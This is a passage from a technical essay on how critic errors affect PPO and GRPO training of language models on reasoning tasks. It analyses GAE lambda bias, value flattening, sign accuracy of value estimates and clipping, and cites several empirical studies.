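The error at the prompt lowers both advantages by 0.1, so the gap between them doesn't change. The error after A shrinks the gap unless $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$, but a smaller $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ also makes the estimates less noisy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, states the trade-off generally. The policy gradient is unbiased at $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$ however wrong the critic is, but an inaccurate critic biases it when $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} < 1$. The derivation in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues,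 2025) removes only the baseline $\hat V_t$. The later estimates, which depend on the chosen token, remain in the formula, so the derivation doesn't support the paper's claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias for any $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$.

Whether critic errors have to change between iterations depends on $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$. Below 1, an error at the next state averages out only if it varies. At 1, the critic can make the same error in every iteration without biasing the update, because PPO learns only from tokens that the policy has sampled. If the critic overrates the prompt by 0.1, sampling A lowers A's logit by 0.05 times the step size, and sampling B raises it by the same amount. A and B are equally likely, so the average change over 100 samples is typically just 0.005 times the step size. The constant error therefore adds noise that differs from batch to batch.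 This holds exactly for the first gradient step on a batch, before the policy has moved away from the one that produced the data.

Training the critic also requires choosing $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$. The critic's target is $\hat V_t + \hat A_t$, which gives $R$ a weight of $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}^{T-t}$ and the critic's earlier predictions a total weight of $1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}^{T-t}$. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 0.95$, old predictions make up 99.4% of the target 100 tokens before the last, so the critic can retain most of its old errors. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$, the target is just $R$. Yuan and colleagues therefore use 1 for the critic and a smaller value for the policy.

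### A group mean instead of a critic

GRPO does without a critic. It draws several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and rescales the result by the standard deviation. With eight responses and a success rate of 0.5, the mean has a standard error of 0.18. Every group is new, so this sampling noise changes from batch to batch. (Each response's own reward is part of the mean, which shrinks the advantages by an eighth on average but does not change their direction.)

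The group mean also serves as the baseline for every token, although the value changes along the response. This mismatch makes the update noisier but doesn't bias it, for the same reason that a critic error at the current state doesn't. After token A in the example, the true value is 0.8. The mean squared advantage of the later tokens is 0.16 with an exact critic and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5, so reaching the same precision with that baseline takes about 1.6 times as many samples. When the true value is 0.99, it takes 25 times as many. The benefit of an accurate critic could therefore be largest late in a response, when the outcome is nearly settled.

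### How accurate critics are

Some critic errors are present before training starts. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Yuan and colleagues found that the early tokens of a response then get advantages that are too high, and they attribute a collapse in response length to this. With a 32-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Pretraining the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy raised this to 29.4%, and using separate values of $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ for the critic and policy raised it to 41.9%.

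Critic errors can shrink during training. *S3AC* (2026) compared two pretrained critics for a 35-billion-parameter model. One was trained on responses from policies of different strengths, and the other only on responses from the initial policy. The first predicted rewards better early on, but the gap narrowed as the second adapted. In *VinePPO* (2024), the share of critic predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose from a low level to 65%, with the true value estimated from 256 continuations per reasoning step. The errors were larger in later steps, where an accurate critic would help most.

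More recent measurements suggest that much of what the critic learns is the prompt's average difficulty. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses and tested the critic on about 5,000 partial solutions to math problems. They estimated each true value from 20 continuations. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161 on new data and 0.152 on data it had trained on. Using the mean reward of 40 responses to the same prompt as the estimate gave a similar error of 0.164.

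Some of this error comes from noise in the reference values, since an estimate from 20 continuations of a state with a value of 0.5 is off by 0.09 on average. But averaging the rewards of responses that had produced the same numbers up to that point reduced the error to 0.136, though this did not help on science questions.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated success rates by sampling 128 to 256 continuations at 19 points in each response of a 4-billion-parameter model. The estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat at every stage of training, a problem they call value flattening. The critic became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

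One cause they identify is the critic's loss. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$, all tokens in a response have the same target $R$, and the average squared error is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat V_t - \bar V)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the mean prediction for the response. The last term penalizes any variation within the response, even if the true values vary. With unlimited data the true values would still minimize the expected loss, but a long partial response almost never occurs twice, so the critic has only one outcome to learn from at each state. The second cause is that neighboring tokens produce similar gradients, which pull their predictions together.

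Li and colleagues then applied the critic's loss at only three positions per response, plus a fourth in long ones. This cut the squared error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position, and raised the average math score from 37.6% to 45.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose only from 48.5% to 50.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether critics correctly predict the direction of value changes. At five points in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, they generated eight responses to each of 64 prompts and estimated reference values at nine positions per response, using 128 continuations for each position. The PPO critic predicted the correct sign of the change between neighboring positions 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Noise in the reference values does not explain most of these errors, because two thirds of the nonzero changes at the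 last checkpoint were larger than one standard error, whereas chance alone would produce one third.

The proposed critic, TPPO, outputs an increment for each token and sums these to get the log-odds of success. It raised the average math score from 37.5% to 45.9%. But with both kinds of critic trained on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO predicted the sign correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the standard critic. It is unclear whether such a small improvement explains the higher score. The signs of the advantages also reportedly became 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate. However, when rewards are 0 or 1 and value estimates lie strictly between them, the sign of $R - \hat V_t$ depends only on $R$. The difference must therefore come from predictions at or beyond those limits, or from states whose estimated true value is exactly 0 or 1.

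### Whether these errors recur

Flat value estimates are better evidence of systematic critic error than low accuracy at every checkpoint. A critic that rates every state in a response at about 0.5 underrates a state worth 0.9 by 0.4, and it will do so again at the next iteration if it is still flat. Low accuracy could also come from random guessing, which would get half the signs right at each checkpoint but make independent errors each time.

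What this does to the policy again depends on $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$. If the critic outputs the same number $c$ at every state of a response, all the estimated value changes except the last are zero, and

$$\hat A_t = \lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}^{\,T-t}\,(R - c).$$

With a flat critic, a smaller $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor for responses of equal length. At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the last gets 0.6% of the advantage it would get at $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$. This makes learning very slow at the start of long responses, though the flat critic does not reverse the ranking of tokens. Averaging over iterations cannot restore the lost signal.

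Yuan and colleagues found that a smaller $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ can still work. With a pretrained critic, accuracy on AIME was 29.4% when the policy used $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$, 41.9% at 0.99, 41.3% at 0.95 and 34.3% at 0.9. At 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.00004 for a token 1,000 places earlier, so the critic determines almost all of that token's advantage. Their critic may have been less flat than those in the later studies, or the gain may have come from concentrating the updates on the last part of the response. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1 as finding the opposite, that PPO worked better with $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$ than with 0.95.

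Wang and Li and their colleagues used $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$ in their main experiments. With this setting, critic errors add noise to the first gradient step on each batch but do not bias it, even if the errors recur. A better critic reduces this noise, so less averaging over batches is needed.

### Does PPO average past advantages?

The averaging theorems assume an explicit KL penalty toward the previous policy, but PPO clips instead. For each token it maximizes

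$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and 0.2 is a common clipping width. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8.

The exact KL-penalized update changes a token's log-probability in proportion to its estimated advantage, up to a term common to all tokens, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Clipping does not preserve this proportionality, because an update that stops at the clipping limit depends only on the sign of the advantage. Suppose a token gets estimated advantages of 0.6, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 in four successive batches. The average is positive, but if PPO moved the ratio exactly to the clipping limit each time,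 with a clipping range of 0.2, the token's probability would be multiplied by $1.2\times 0.8^3 = 0.61$.

Training on reasoning tasks often stops well short of that limit. Li and colleagues generate 512 responses at a time and take two gradient steps, each on 256 of them. Clipping has no effect on the first step, because all ratios equal 1, and almost none on the second, because the policy has barely moved. PPO then averages past advantages only in the way that any policy gradient method with small steps does.

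Language model training usually doesn't combine several critic estimates for the same state. Wang and colleagues train on about 30,000 problems with 64 prompts per batch, so a problem recurs only after about 470 batches, and the same partial response almost never recurs. Critic errors, like reward errors, can then cancel only across similar texts.

*Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes clipping the product $\rho_t\hat A_t$ instead of the ratio $\rho_t$. A token whose product lies outside the limits contributes no gradient, so the method resembles a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values. This protects the policy against very large critic errors but also discards large, correct advantages, such as those from a rare success on a hard problem. The method improved math accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO. The comparison does not show how many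 of the discarded advantages were errors.

No published study appears to have measured whether critic errors cancel across iterations in a language model. Davey and colleagues measured cancellation only in small control tasks. The accuracy studies come close to measuring it in language models, but Wang and colleagues generated new responses at every checkpoint, so their results do not show whether the critic repeats its error at a given state.

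The test suggested earlier for small control tasks, which measures how errors correlate across iterations, could be adapted to language models. The experimenter would keep a fixed set of partial responses, each with several possible next tokens, and use fresh continuations to estimate their true values at every checkpoint. Sampling 128 continuations for each of 500 states at ten checkpoints would take 640,000 continuations, about a ninth of the 5.9 million that Wang and colleagues used.
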